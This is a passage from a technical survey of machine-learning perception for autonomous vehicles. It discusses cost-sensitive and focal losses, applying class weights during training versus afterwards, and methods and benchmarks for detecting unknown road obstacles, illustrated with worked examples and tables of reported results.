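A developer can also multiply the corrections by accident. If the developer includes every example of a person ten times and then applies a cost weight of 99, the odds of a person rise by a factor of 990.

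The term "cost-sensitive" covers both purposes, so the literature is easy to misread. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning of Deep Feature Representations from Imbalanced Data*, Khan, Hayat and colleagues (2015) set the costs automatically from statistics of the training data, such as how common the classes are and how hard they are to separate. The costs modify the network's final scores only during training. They report better results than their baselines on six image datasets, but the method does not account for which errors would injure someone.

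### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for a problem specific to detectors, which score far more background positions than objects. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, then

loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln(p)

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the extra factor almost removes the loss from examples that the network already gets right. Suppose an image has 100,000 background positions with p = 0.99 and ten objects with p = 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the background contributes about 1,005 to the total loss and the objects 23. Under focal loss, the background contributes about 0.1 and the objects 19, so training concentrates on the objects.

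Focal loss weights examples by difficulty rather than by the cost of errors. A leaf and a pedestrian get the same weight if the network assigns their correct classes the same probability. Focal loss also devotes a larger share of training to suppressing detections of unlabelled objects. If the network gives an unlabelled mattress a probability of 0.88 for "car", the loss falls only from 2.1 under cross-entropy to 1.6, while the loss for empty road nearly vanishes.

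The outputs also move away from the true probabilities. For two classes and γ = 2, the average loss for an object with a true probability of 90% is lowest at an output of about 69%. A true probability of 0.2% becomes an output of about 9%. The order of the outputs stays the same, so a developer can correct them afterwards. But a planner that used them directly with a low braking threshold would stop far too often.

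### Losses based on a class hierarchy

Specifying a cost for every pair of classes is impractical when there are many classes. A class hierarchy provides a substitute by treating confusions between closely related classes as minor. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) proposed two modifications of cross-entropy that use such a hierarchy.

The first, hierarchical cross-entropy, uses the fact that the probability of a specific class is a product of probabilities along its path through the tree. If "human" is the parent of pedestrian and cyclist, then

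p(pedestrian) = p(human) × p(pedestrian, given human)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the developer can weight each part separately:

loss = −λ₁ ln(p(human)) − λ₂ ln(p(pedestrian, given human))

If the network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.6 for the correct class, the ordinary loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to cyclist or to bag. With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, the loss is still 0.51 if the 0.4 goes to cyclist, since p(human) is then 1, but it is 1.02 if the 0.4 goes to bag.

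If all the branches from a given parent have the same weight, that weight multiplies the whole cross-entropy for the choice at that parent. The true probabilities therefore still minimize this loss, and the weights affect only which errors training prioritizes.

The second modification replaces each label with a soft label that gives some probability to related classes. The target for class j, when the labelled class is k, is proportional to

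exp(−β d(j, k))

where d is the distance between the classes in the tree. With β = 1 and distances of 1 from pedestrian to cyclist and 2 from pedestrian to bag, the targets for a pedestrian are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This changes the best output even for an object that is certainly a pedestrian. Unlike the soft labels that record annotators' disagreement, these targets describe the tree rather than the photograph.

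### Fewer bad mistakes or more minor ones

Bertinetto and colleagues reported that both losses outperformed earlier methods on several measures. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, found a flaw in one of those measures, the average severity of a network's mistakes. If a network makes 100 mistakes with an average severity of 4, adding 50 mistakes with a severity of 1 makes the network worse but lowers the average to 3.

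Karthik and colleagues retrained the networks on two large datasets, tieredImageNet-H and iNaturalist-H, and counted the mistakes at each level of severity. The hierarchy-aware losses mostly added minor mistakes and left the number of severe ones about the same. When the team averaged severity over all images, counting correct answers as zero, none of these losses clearly beat ordinary cross-entropy on the network's first choice.

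Soft labels did improve the ranking of the other classes. On iNaturalist-H, with β = 30, they reduced the average tree distance of the top five classes from 1.84 to 1.55. Accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.2%.

The team's alternative was to train with ordinary cross-entropy and then apply the expected-cost rule, using tree distances as costs. This improved the ranking more than any of the hierarchy-aware losses did, with almost no loss of accuracy. It improved the first choice only marginally, and a theorem in the paper explains why. If the top class has a probability above 0.5, costs based on tree distance never change the choice, because switching to another class adds the distance between the two when the top class is right and saves at most that distance when it is wrong.

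The theorem does not apply to unequal costs such as those in driving, where braking can be right even when the object is probably a bag. Applying costs afterwards can therefore matter much more for a car than it did in these experiments.

The losses also affected calibration. The table gives the average calibration error before and after temperature scaling. A higher α or a lower β makes a loss follow the hierarchy more closely.

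| Training loss | tieredImageNet-H, before | After | iNaturalist-H, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 1.6% | 1.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.6 | 6.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Soft labels, β = 15 | 7.1% | 4.8% | 34.6% | 16.6% |
| Soft labels, β = 4 | 57.2% | 11.1% | 19.3% | 11.5% |

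Hierarchical cross-entropy can leave the outputs that minimize the loss unchanged, which is consistent with its calibration staying close to the baseline at low settings. Soft labels change those outputs, and their calibration is much worse.

Building the class tree into the loss also makes the network depend on the tree being right. When Karthik and colleagues randomly shuffled the classes within the tree, training pushed the networks to fit the meaningless groups, whereas correcting the predictions after training still left most first choices unchanged. A mistake in a hierarchy or cost matrix is also much easier to fix if the hierarchy or matrix is used only after training.

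### Costs during training or afterwards

In a November 2025 working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Autor and colleagues compared using class weights during training with applying them afterward. In one arm, they trained networks with a weight of 99 on one class and 1 on the others. In the other, they trained the same networks with ordinary cross-entropy and then applied the formula wₖqₖ / Σwq to the outputs. They scored both arms with the weighted loss, which only the first arm was trained to reduce.

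The first task was to diagnose disease from 91,324 chest X-rays, each with one label. For this, the team trained a DenseNet, a type of deep image network, for 40 epochs (passes through the data). The second task was to classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs with a vision transformer, a newer design. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The team scaled the weights so that both arms had the same initial loss, and ran each comparison five times.

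The table gives the averages. Classification utility measures correct decisions, counting a correct answer on the emphasised class 99 times as much as one on another class.

| Emphasised class | Loss, costs in training | Loss, costs afterwards | Reduction | Utility, costs in training | Utility, costs afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
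| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the costs after training gave a lower average loss in every case. In every case but infiltration, the worst run with this method beat the best run with costs in training. A seventh comparison, which weighted each disease by the inverse of its frequency, gave a similar result, with a reduction of 3.73%.

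The improvement in decisions was much smaller. For cats, a 27.3% lower loss raised utility by only 0.1%, because both networks already recognised nearly all of them. Utility did not change for two of the diseases and rose by 5.8% for pneumonia. Pneumonia makes up about 0.3% of the training images, and a similar share of the test set would be roughly 55 X-rays, so a few different answers could change the pneumonia result noticeably. The team also chose the best epoch using the test data, which inflates the results for both networks, though not obviously for one more than the other.

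Weighted training was still much better than ignoring the costs. For pneumonia, the ordinary network with uncorrected outputs had a significantly higher weighted loss than the network trained with weights. A developer who cannot change the decision step therefore has good reason to use class weights.

Elkan conjectured in 2001 that including costs in training would make little difference if the decision step already included them. Three of the working paper's four researchers had earlier found only small effects when a network had to distinguish pneumonia from everything else. They suggest that the harm from weighting grows with the number of classes.

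### Why weighting might weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results by noting that the loss rewards both choosing good outputs given what the network can already distinguish and learning to distinguish more. Weighting handles the first correctly but can weaken the reward for the second. With weights of 99 and 1, a true probability of 0.50 gives an output of 0.99, and a true probability of 0.90 gives 0.999. Telling such images apart barely changes the output, so it barely reduces the loss.

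The table gives the calculated reduction in average loss when the network learns a feature that splits one group of images into two halves with different probabilities of pneumonia. Each row covers one such split, and the weights are scaled to average 1.

| Probability before | Probabilities after | Reduction, ordinary loss | Reduction, weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% and 90% | 0.368 | 0.017 |
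| 1% | 0.1% and 1.9% | 0.0050 | 0.0057 |

Weighting cuts the reward for learning the feature by a factor of about 20 in the first row but increases it slightly in the second. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this exception and say weighting could conceivably help in tasks where early learning is very easy.

The exception may matter for driving, where the braking threshold can be as low as 0.2% and most objects on the road are easy to tell from people. The useful distinctions are then mostly between very small probabilities. The experiments on X-rays and everyday photographs don't settle whether weighting would help or hurt in this case.

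Uneven training steps are another possible explanation, besides incentives. With a batch size of 16 and pneumonia in 0.3% of images, about 95% of training batches contain no pneumonia, while each pneumonia X-ray in the remaining batches has a weight of 99. This unevenness could make training worse even if the incentives were right. It explains the CIFAR experiments less well, because their classes were balanced and their batches were much larger.

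### Weights that lose their effect

A weighted loss can also lose its effect on a network's decisions as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number.

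The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation, but agreement this high still suggests that the weights had little lasting effect.

This seems to contradict the formula for the best output, but the formula assumes unlimited data. A large network can memorise a finite training set. Once it fits every label, it no longer has to trade errors on one class against errors on another. If the logit of the correct class exceeds the other by m, and m is large, the weighted loss is approximately

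w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as reducing the lead by ln 99, or about 4.6. That is a large change when typical leads are around 5. But further training keeps increasing the leads, and once they reach 100, a difference of 4.6 hardly moves the boundary between the classes. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this effect based on these leads, or margins.

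Some common training techniques preserve part of the weighting's effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, limits how far the leads grow. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, also helped, although Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. The effective cost ratio therefore depends on the strength of the regularisation and on when training stops, which is awkward for developers. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats this concern.

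Few developers train for 1,000 epochs. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. This usually takes three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the model's decisions took more than 100 to settle. Class weights will therefore often have some effect in practice, but developers have to measure how much. In Autor and colleagues' experiments, the best results came within the first ten epochs, so the fading effect of the weights probably does not explain why weighted training did worse.

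Changing the data had a more lasting effect than weighting the loss. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class, the network assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss did not restore the balance. They suggest removing examples as an alternative to weights when the training set is large enough.

Memorisation also makes correcting for costs after training less effective. If a network wrongly gives the person class a probability of 0.0001, multiplying the odds by 99 raises it only to about 0.01.

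### Experiments in which cost-sensitive training helped

In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems*, Volk and Singer (2021) reached the opposite conclusion from Autor and colleagues. They compared five methods on images of skin lesions, breast tissue, faces and leaves. Their own method, AdaCSL, starts with class-weighted cross-entropy. After each epoch, it finds the decision threshold that gives the lowest cost on held-out images. If that threshold is not 0.5, AdaCSL adjusts the weight for the next epoch to move the best threshold to 0.5. Because these adjustments are based on the network's actual decisions, they address the problem of weights not having their intended effect.

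The table gives the total cost on the skin images, where missing a melanoma costs 8, 24 or 40 times as much as a false alarm.

| Method | Cost ratio 8 | Cost ratio 24 | Cost ratio 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 1,001 | 1,895 | 6,012 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy, adjusted threshold | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 824 | 1,090 | 1,400 |
| AdaCSL | 658 | 959 | 1,345 |

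AdaCSL had the lowest cost in all 12 tests across the four datasets, and plain class weighting beat unadjusted cross-entropy in 10 of the 11 tests that included it. This is consistent with Autor and colleagues' claim that using weights is better than ignoring the costs.

The comparison with costs applied after training is much weaker. With an adjusted threshold, the cost on the skin images was exactly 2,000 at every ratio and accuracy was 11.83%, close to the share of melanomas in the dataset. On the leaves, accuracy was 32.34%, the same as the share of healthy leaves. The system seems to have put every image in the positive class both times. A sensible threshold would not do that, so these results show a failed adjustment rather than the limits of the approach. They are still a warning that adjusting a threshold can go badly wrong when the probabilities are poor.

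*Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning with Layer-Wise Cost Estimation* (Chung and Lin, 2016) trains networks to estimate costs directly. It replaces the final softmax with one output per class, which estimates the cost of choosing that class, and the system picks the class with the lowest estimate. Each hidden layer also gets extra outputs that estimate the same costs, so that the early features carry information about costs too. The training loss is the error of the final estimates plus a weighted sum of the errors in the hidden layers' estimates.

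This method outperformed an earlier cost-sensitive network at every depth tested on handwritten digits and the two CIFAR datasets, with randomly generated costs. Another test used Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, and set the cost of an error to the number of steps between the two classes in a tree. Mistaking a baseball bat for a baseball glove cost 2, and mistaking it for a tennis racket cost 4. For most settings of the weight on the hidden layers, the method beat AlexNet trained without costs. Chung and Lin did not test AlexNet with the expected-cost rule applied to its probabilities, so their results do not show that the costs had to be included in training.

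Together, these studies favour training a classifier normally and applying costs afterwards, provided its probabilities are reliable. This also makes it easier to update the costs, which for a car change from moment to moment. If a truck starts following closely, the planner can raise the cost of braking at once. With a cost ratio built into training, the system would first have to undo the ratio's effect on the outputs.

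### Safety-weighted losses for driving detectors

A detector has to find and box objects as well as classify them, and a later step cannot apply costs to an object the detector never reported. The case for safety-weighted training is therefore stronger in detection than in classification. The experiments above did not test this, since they all classified whole images or sentences.

A detector's loss is a sum over many positions, and a safety-weighted loss multiplies each term by the danger of an error there. For example, the weight could depend on t, the number of seconds before the car would reach that position:

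w = 1 + 9 exp(−t / 2)

An object one second away then has a weight of about 6.5, and one ten seconds away has a weight of about 1.1.

The effect depends on which loss terms are weighted. If the weight applies to every candidate at a given position, including background, it scales the whole loss there. The best output is still the true probability, and training puts more emphasis on accuracy near the car. If the weight applies only to labelled objects, it acts as a class weight that varies with distance. One second away, the best output for a true probability of 0.10 is then 0.42. The detector misses fewer nearby objects but raises more false alarms close to the car, where they are most likely to cause hard braking.

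The same idea applies to the position of the box. Placing the near edge of a pedestrian's box too far from the car is more dangerous than placing it too close, so a developer can weight each metre of error by 9 in the dangerous direction and by 1 in the other. The average loss is then lowest when the predicted edge is too far away only 10% of the time. A planner could get a similar effect by adding a fixed margin to every box, but a detector trained with this loss can make the margin larger when the position is more uncertain.

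Results from classification suggest that the weights may have little effect on a network that fits its training data almost perfectly. Very large weights on a few nearby pedestrians could also make training unstable. A fair test would compare the weighted detector with one trained without the weights, whose score thresholds vary with distance. The evaluation metric should also reflect danger, since a detector that improves near the car at the expense of distant objects may score lower on average precision.

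Safety weights also depend on the annotations. If a weight applies to every nearby position, it also increases the penalty for detecting unlabelled objects. For an unlabelled mattress one second ahead, the penalty is multiplied by about 6.5. Training therefore suppresses detections of unlabelled objects most strongly where the vehicle is most likely to hit them.

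## Detecting obstacles without naming them

A detector trained on labelled bounding boxes can learn to ignore a mattress, but lidar pulses still reflect off it. A system can therefore detect that something is in the road before identifying it. It can group sensor points into objects, mark which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, or score how much an image region looks like an object of any kind.

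### Grouping lidar points

The simplest method needs no training. The software removes the lidar points that lie on the road surface, then groups the rest by distance. DBSCAN, a common clustering algorithm, does this in four steps:

1. Choose a radius, such as 0.5 metres, and a minimum number of points, such as five.
2. Find the core points, which have at least five points within 0.5 metres, counting themselves.
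3. Join core points that lie within 0.5 metres of each other into one cluster, and continue until no more can join.
4. Add any other point within 0.5 metres of a core point, and discard the rest as noise.

The system treats each cluster as an obstacle with a position and a size, whether the object is a car or a mattress. A person walking a bicycle usually forms a single cluster, so the system doesn't have to choose between two classes.

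The right radius depends on distance. A lidar that takes readings 0.2 degrees apart places a point every 7 centimetres across an object 20 metres away, but only every 35 centimetres at 100 metres. A radius large enough to group the points on a distant mattress into one object would also merge two pedestrians standing side by side near the car. If the mattress is lying flat, the step that removes the road can remove most of the mattress too.

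Newer systems cluster learned features instead of raw positions. Mohan and colleagues describe OSIS, a 2020 system that learns similar feature vectors for points on the same object, whatever its class, and runs DBSCAN on those vectors. They say it separates new objects from background poorly. Their system, ULOPS, first marks a voxel as unknown if its uncertainty is at least three standard deviations above the mean, then clusters only the marked voxels. If the mean and standard deviation come from a single scan, ULOPS can never mark more than a tenth of that scan as unknown, because no more than a tenth of any set of numbers can lie that far above their mean.

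Identifying the unknown voxels matters more than clustering them. When Mohan and colleagues trained ULOPS without labelled unknowns and identified those voxels by softmax confidence, it scored 0.5% on a measure that combines finding unknown objects with outlining them correctly. It scored 27.9% when they used evidential uncertainty instead.

The full ULOPS system, trained with labelled unknowns, found 47.3% of the unknown objects in KITTI-360, and the earlier system OWL found 45.1%. When the test excluded kinds of unknown object that had appeared in training, ULOPS found 45.3% and OWL found only 28.6%. On nuScenes, ULOPS found only 30.6%.

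### Using motion

A tracker can match each cluster with the nearest one in the next scan and estimate its velocity from the shift. At ten scans per second, a pedestrian crossing the road at 1.3 metres per second moves 13 centimetres between scans. At a distance of 50 metres, that is less than the 17 centimetres between neighbouring lidar points, so one pair of scans is not enough. Over half a second the pedestrian moves 65 centimetres, which is much easier to measure.

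Radar measures speed in a single reading, from the change in frequency of the reflected wave, but only along the line between the radar and the object. If the woman is moving at 1.3 metres per second, 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left, only about 0.1 metres per second of her speed is towards the car. Radar therefore measures little of the speed of people crossing the road and much more of the speed of oncoming traffic.

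Motion lets the planner forecast an object's path without knowing its class, though it does not help detect a stationary object such as a mattress. In Tempe, a tracker that ignored classes could have kept one history for the woman and her bicycle and projected her path into the SUV's lane, provided that the clustering had grouped the two as one object.

### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid does not need to separate objects at all. It divides the space around the car into cells and estimates whether each cell contains anything. Moravec and Elfes made maps of this kind from sonar readings in 1985. In the standard version, each new reading changes the odds that a cell is occupied:

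new odds = old odds × P(reading if occupied) / P(reading if free)

Suppose a cell reflects a beam with probability 0.7 if it is occupied and 0.3 if it is free. If the odds that the cell is occupied start even, three reflections raise them to (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93. Three beams that then pass through the cell bring the odds back to even. The calculation does not use the object's class, so it is the same for a mattress and a car.

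The classic method assumes a static scene, as Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Occ3D*. When a pedestrian walks away, the cells she has left still count as occupied until enough beams have passed through them.

Many newer systems use a network trained to predict the grid from camera images. Tian and colleagues built two datasets for this, from nuScenes and Waymo recordings. Each frame in the nuScenes version covers 40 metres in each direction and contains 640,000 voxels, each 0.4 metres wide. Every voxel is labelled free, occupied or unobserved, and occupied voxels also have a class. Objects outside the 16 listed classes are all labelled "general object".

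People cannot label voxels from images alone, because images lack accurate depth. The team therefore produced the labels mostly by software:

1. Combine the lidar points from many frames. For a moving object, use its annotated box to line up the points first.
2. Copy class labels to unlabelled points from their nearest labelled neighbours, and reconstruct surfaces to fill holes.
3. Trace a line from the lidar to each point. A voxel that reflects a pulse is occupied, a voxel that the line crosses is free, and all others are unobserved.
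4. Trace lines from the cameras as well, so that scoring covers only voxels that both kinds of sensor could see.
5. Use labelled camera images to trim voxels that extend beyond an object's outline.

*Rebenchmarking Unsupervised Monocular 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2026) describes several other datasets that combine lidar scans, including OpenOccupancy, which adds extensive manual annotation to make up for sparse points.

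The third step avoids the main problem with training on boxes. If annotators skip a mattress, the grid still marks its voxels as occupied because the lidar hit it, so training rewards the network for predicting that something is there.

The handling of moving objects still depends on the taxonomy. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that some moving objects, such as running animals, may have no box, which blurs them in the combined points. A dog running at 5 metres per second could leave a 5-metre trail of occupied voxels for every second of recording.

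### Scores for general objects

Tian and colleagues tested several camera networks, including their own, CTF-Occ. The table gives the intersection over union for general objects and for the most familiar class.

| Network | General object, nuScenes | Car, nuScenes | General object, Waymo | Vehicle, Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVDet | 4.4% | 34.5% | 0.1% | 13.1% |
| BEVFormer | 5.9% | 42.4% | 3.5% | 17.2% |
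| TPVFormer | 7.2% | 45.9% | 3.9% | 17.9% |
| CTF-Occ | 8.1% | 42.2% | 6.3% | 28.1% |

These networks date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The figures also combine two errors with very different consequences. If a network labels a mattress's voxels as a car, it scores nothing for "general object", but the planner still avoids them. If it predicts free space, the vehicle may drive into the mattress, so a developer would need to count that error separately.

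Small objects also score badly for geometric reasons. If an object is two voxels wide and the prediction is shifted by one voxel, the intersection over union falls to a third. A flat mattress 20 centimetres thick can share a layer of voxels with the road surface, and each voxel has only one label.

CTF-Occ also contains a classifier, trained with its own loss, that predicts only whether a voxel is empty. The network uses this prediction to choose which voxels to process in more detail. A planner could use an output like this directly, since the output does not depend on the class list.

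### Scoring how object-like a region is

A camera detector can also look for unknown objects without a grid. The small classifier that Zhang and colleagues added to Deformable DETR, part of a system called NAN-SPOT, estimates whether a box contains any object. The system then applies three rules:

- If the highest class probability is above a threshold, report a known object.
- If it is below the threshold but the objectness score is high, report an unknown object.
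- If both are low, treat the box as background.

The team chose a threshold of 0.25 by testing a range of values on held-out images and balancing average precision on known objects against recall on unknown ones (the share of them that the detector finds). With this threshold, the system would report a person walking a bicycle as known even if pedestrian and bicycle each had a probability of 0.5.

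The table compares NAN-SPOT with the four fully retrained detectors on COCO-Open, the team's relabelled set of photographs, which contains 1,853 unknown objects.

| Detector | Recall of unknown objects | Unknown objects reported as a known class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAT | 9.6% | 4,131 |
| OW-DETR | 13.5% | 3,755 |
| HYP-OW | 37.5% | 881 |
| PROB | 37.6% | 1,855 |
| NAN-SPOT | 39.2% | 308 |

Some counts in the last column exceed the number of unknown objects, presumably because a detector can place several boxes on one object. NAN-SPOT's recall is only slightly higher than PROB's, but it mislabels far fewer unknown objects. The recall figures are averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, so the share of objects that NAN-SPOT found with at least 50% overlap is higher than 39.2%.

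NAN-SPOT's recall was 48.1% on nearly the same images with the older, less complete labels. The objects that the earlier annotators skipped were apparently also harder for the detector to find. A test with incomplete labels can therefore make a detector look better than it is.

The term "object" also needs a definition. Zhang and colleagues removed photographs of dishes such as soup because it was unclear whether each vegetable piece counted as an object. In road scenes, it is similarly unclear whether manhole covers, puddles and painted figures count. The team showed only a few road scenes, in which NAN-SPOT marked road barriers and a small roadside structure as unknown objects.

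### Unknown objects in a driving dataset

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) defines outliers partly by location. An object outside its 19 known classes counts as an outlier if it is on or right next to a surface such as a road, parking area or kerb, but a permanent fixture away from the road, such as a bench, does not.

The dataset has 12,661 frames from six cameras and a lidar, recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The training scenes contain no outliers, but the test scenes contain objects such as cardboard boxes, chairs, ladders and shopping carts that the team either placed there or came across while driving. A system has to assign each lidar point to one of the 19 known classes or to the outlier class.

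The best system, LIDO, had an AUROC of 91.7%. At the threshold that caught 95% of outlier points, it also flagged 32.66% of known points. Yan and colleagues then set each system's threshold on separate validation scenes and measured intersection over union on the test scenes, where LIDO scored only 1.07% for the outlier class.

The rarity of outliers explains most of the gap between 91.7% and 1.07%. Systems that flagged almost everything scored about 0.3%, which suggests that outliers make up roughly 0.3% of the points, or 300 in a scan of 100,000. LIDO would catch 285 of them and wrongly flag about 32,600 other points, for an overlap of 285 / (300 + 32,600), or about 0.9%.

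A planner responds to obstacles rather than single points, so grouping the flagged points and checking them over several scans could remove many false alarms. The benchmark doesn't measure this because it tests each frame separately. But false flags covered a third of all known points, which is too many to dismiss as scattered noise. They also worsened recognition of the known classes, where LIDO's average fell from 41.0% to 23.0% once it could assign points to the outlier class.

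When Yan and colleagues added camera images to one lidar network, its score on known classes in familiar scenes rose from 35.0% to 48.4%, but its AUROC for outliers fell with all five anomaly scores they tried. How well an anomaly score worked also depended on the network. RbA, a score meant to pick out regions that match no known class, had an AUROC of 89.8% with one lidar network and 50.7% with another, which is close to guessing.

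SegmentMeIfYouCan, a 2021 benchmark by Chan and colleagues, tests the same ability on pixels in camera images. One of its two tracks has unusual objects anywhere in the scene, and the other covers only obstacles on the road. The road track excludes buildings and trees, which removes many opportunities for false alarms, so its scores are not comparable with scores on DriveOSS, which includes them.

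### Matching regions to text

Open-vocabulary detectors take their class names as text when they run. They build on networks such as CLIP, which trains on images with captions and learns similar vectors for an image and a matching phrase. For an image region with vector v and a phrase with vector t, the similarity is

s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

One way to choose a name is to divide the similarities by a temperature and apply softmax over the phrases, or prompts. The table shows made-up similarities for a picture of a mattress, with a temperature of 0.01.

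| Prompt | Similarity | Probability with three prompts | Probability with four prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.018 | Below 0.001 |
| Bicycle | 0.19 | 0.007 | Below 0.001 |
| Car | 0.24 | 0.976 | 0.002 |
| Mattress | 0.30 | Not included | 0.997 |

The network can recognise the mattress only if the developer includes "mattress" among the prompts. With three prompts that leave it out, the network makes the same mistake as an ordinary classifier. A detector can instead score each prompt separately, but it then doesn't report a mattress that matches none of them well.

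This still makes adding a class much easier, since the developer writes a word instead of collecting and labelling thousands of examples. The developer could also add a general prompt such as "obstacle", but that prompt is a catch-all class in text form and has the same weaknesses as other catch-all classes.

Text works better as a second step, after the system has detected occupied space. *LegoOcc++* (2026) predicts occupied space together with features that can be matched to text, and for its tests on the nuScenes version of Occ3D it trains without occupancy labels. It reports gains over its predecessor for both objects and background surfaces. If a system like this keeps occupancy separate from naming, it can still detect that something is there when it lacks the prompt needed to name the mattress.

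### Hazards in dashcam video

*COOOL* ("Challenge Of Out-Of-Label"; AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) is a test of unusual hazards with more than 200 dashcam videos. The hazards include kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and plastic bags, as well as ordinary cars and pedestrians. A system has to determine when the driver starts to react, which objects are hazardous and what they are. It is given boxes around the objects, so the test does not measure whether it can find them.

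The final score is the average of the three accuracies. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024), the runner-up team's paper, reports 0.573 for the winner and 0.518 for the runner-up. The runner-up's score averages about 0.82 for the driver's reaction, 0.57 for choosing hazards and 0.16 for naming them. Reaction timing is the easiest, since always answering that the driver had already reacted would score 0.69.

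Picek and colleagues ran an ordinary classifier on each box and treated everything outside a list of safe classes as a hazard. A classifier with 1,000 classes worked badly because it gave pedestrians labels such as "bulletproof vest", and its many similar classes made a safe list hard to write. They switched to one with 100 classes and listed pickup truck, bus, motorcycle, tank and cloud as safe. They included "tank" and "cloud" because the classifier often gave those labels to small or dimly lit vehicles. The list raised accuracy from 0.355 to 0.535, but the system could miss real smoke if the classifier labelled it "cloud".

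Another rule removed objects that moved less than their own width or height in the video, which raised accuracy to 0.570. This rule is risky in a car because an object on a collision course can stay in almost the same place in the image and only grow larger.

The team used Molmo, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text, to name the objects. Accuracy was 16.2% when they asked for five likely class labels and 6.9% when they asked for a short sentence. The prompt for labels also mentioned "various animals on the road", a useful hint for this dataset. The videos were often of poor quality, and newer models may do much better than Molmo, a 2024 model with seven billion parameters. The difference between the two prompts still shows how much accuracy can depend on wording.

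*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the follow-up challenge, which has about 700 videos. Systems estimate the time until a hazard or accident, classify the event, identify its type, list who is involved and judge the severity of any crash. A vision-language model then turns these answers into a written report, which the organisers planned to score with automatic measures and human judges. The challenge aims to find and explain rare events in recorded driving data, so a good result would not show that a model can respond in time on the road.

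Companies also describe systems that combine these methods, but mostly without published tests. According to a speaker biography in *2COOOL*, the AI group at Kodiak Robotics, a self-driving truck company, combines camera, lidar, radar and language signals into a 3D understanding that guides every driving decision. According to another, Aurora's perception system supported the first commercial launch of a fully autonomous truck, in May 2025. Neither biography gives results for unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues write that deployed systems often rely on redundant sensors and cautious fallbacks, such as an emergency stop, instead of explicitly modelling unknown objects.

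An open vocabulary therefore shifts much of the problem to choosing prompts and defining how the planner should respond to every possible label. Developers can give "mattress", "futon" and "sofa cushion" the same cost and motion model, but they have to specify that grouping.

### What the planner loses without a class

An object's class helps the planner predict movement that has not started. A child standing at the kerb and a bin beside her both have a measured speed of zero. Given only that both spaces are occupied, a planner will forecast that both objects stay still. If the perception system also classifies one as a child, who might run at 3 metres per second, the planner can allow for her moving up to 6 metres in two seconds.

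The planner could apply that allowance to every unknown object, but then the car would slow down for every bin. To cover a dog that runs at 10 metres per second, the planner would have to allow 20 metres. Measuring an object's motion helps once it starts to move, but by then the car has less time to brake.

An object's class also indicates how serious a collision would be. Suppose one in 1,000 small objects in the road is a child and the rest are bags. With the earlier penalties of 500 for hitting a person and 1 for a needless stop, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.5 and braking about 1. A planner that cannot tell the objects apart would drive on every time and hit the child. If a classifier gave the child even a 5% probability of being a person, the expected penalty for driving on would rise to 25 and the car would brake, but it could still ignore most of the bags.

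Classification and class-free detection can therefore serve different purposes in the same system. Detecting occupancy and motion can stop the car from entering a space where something is or soon will be, while a class label can add caution around a child or improve the forecast of a cyclist's motion. A label is dangerous when it makes the car less cautious. If the label "bag" allows the car to drive through an occupied space, the probability of a person being there must be below about 0.2% with these losses. Misnaming an object that the car will avoid anyway is much less serious.

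## Measuring safety in driving perception

The usual detector scores weight harmless and dangerous errors equally and leave out objects that have no class. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that weight errors by their consequences, and safety standards call for evidence from developers about hazards that nobody has listed.

### How average precision works

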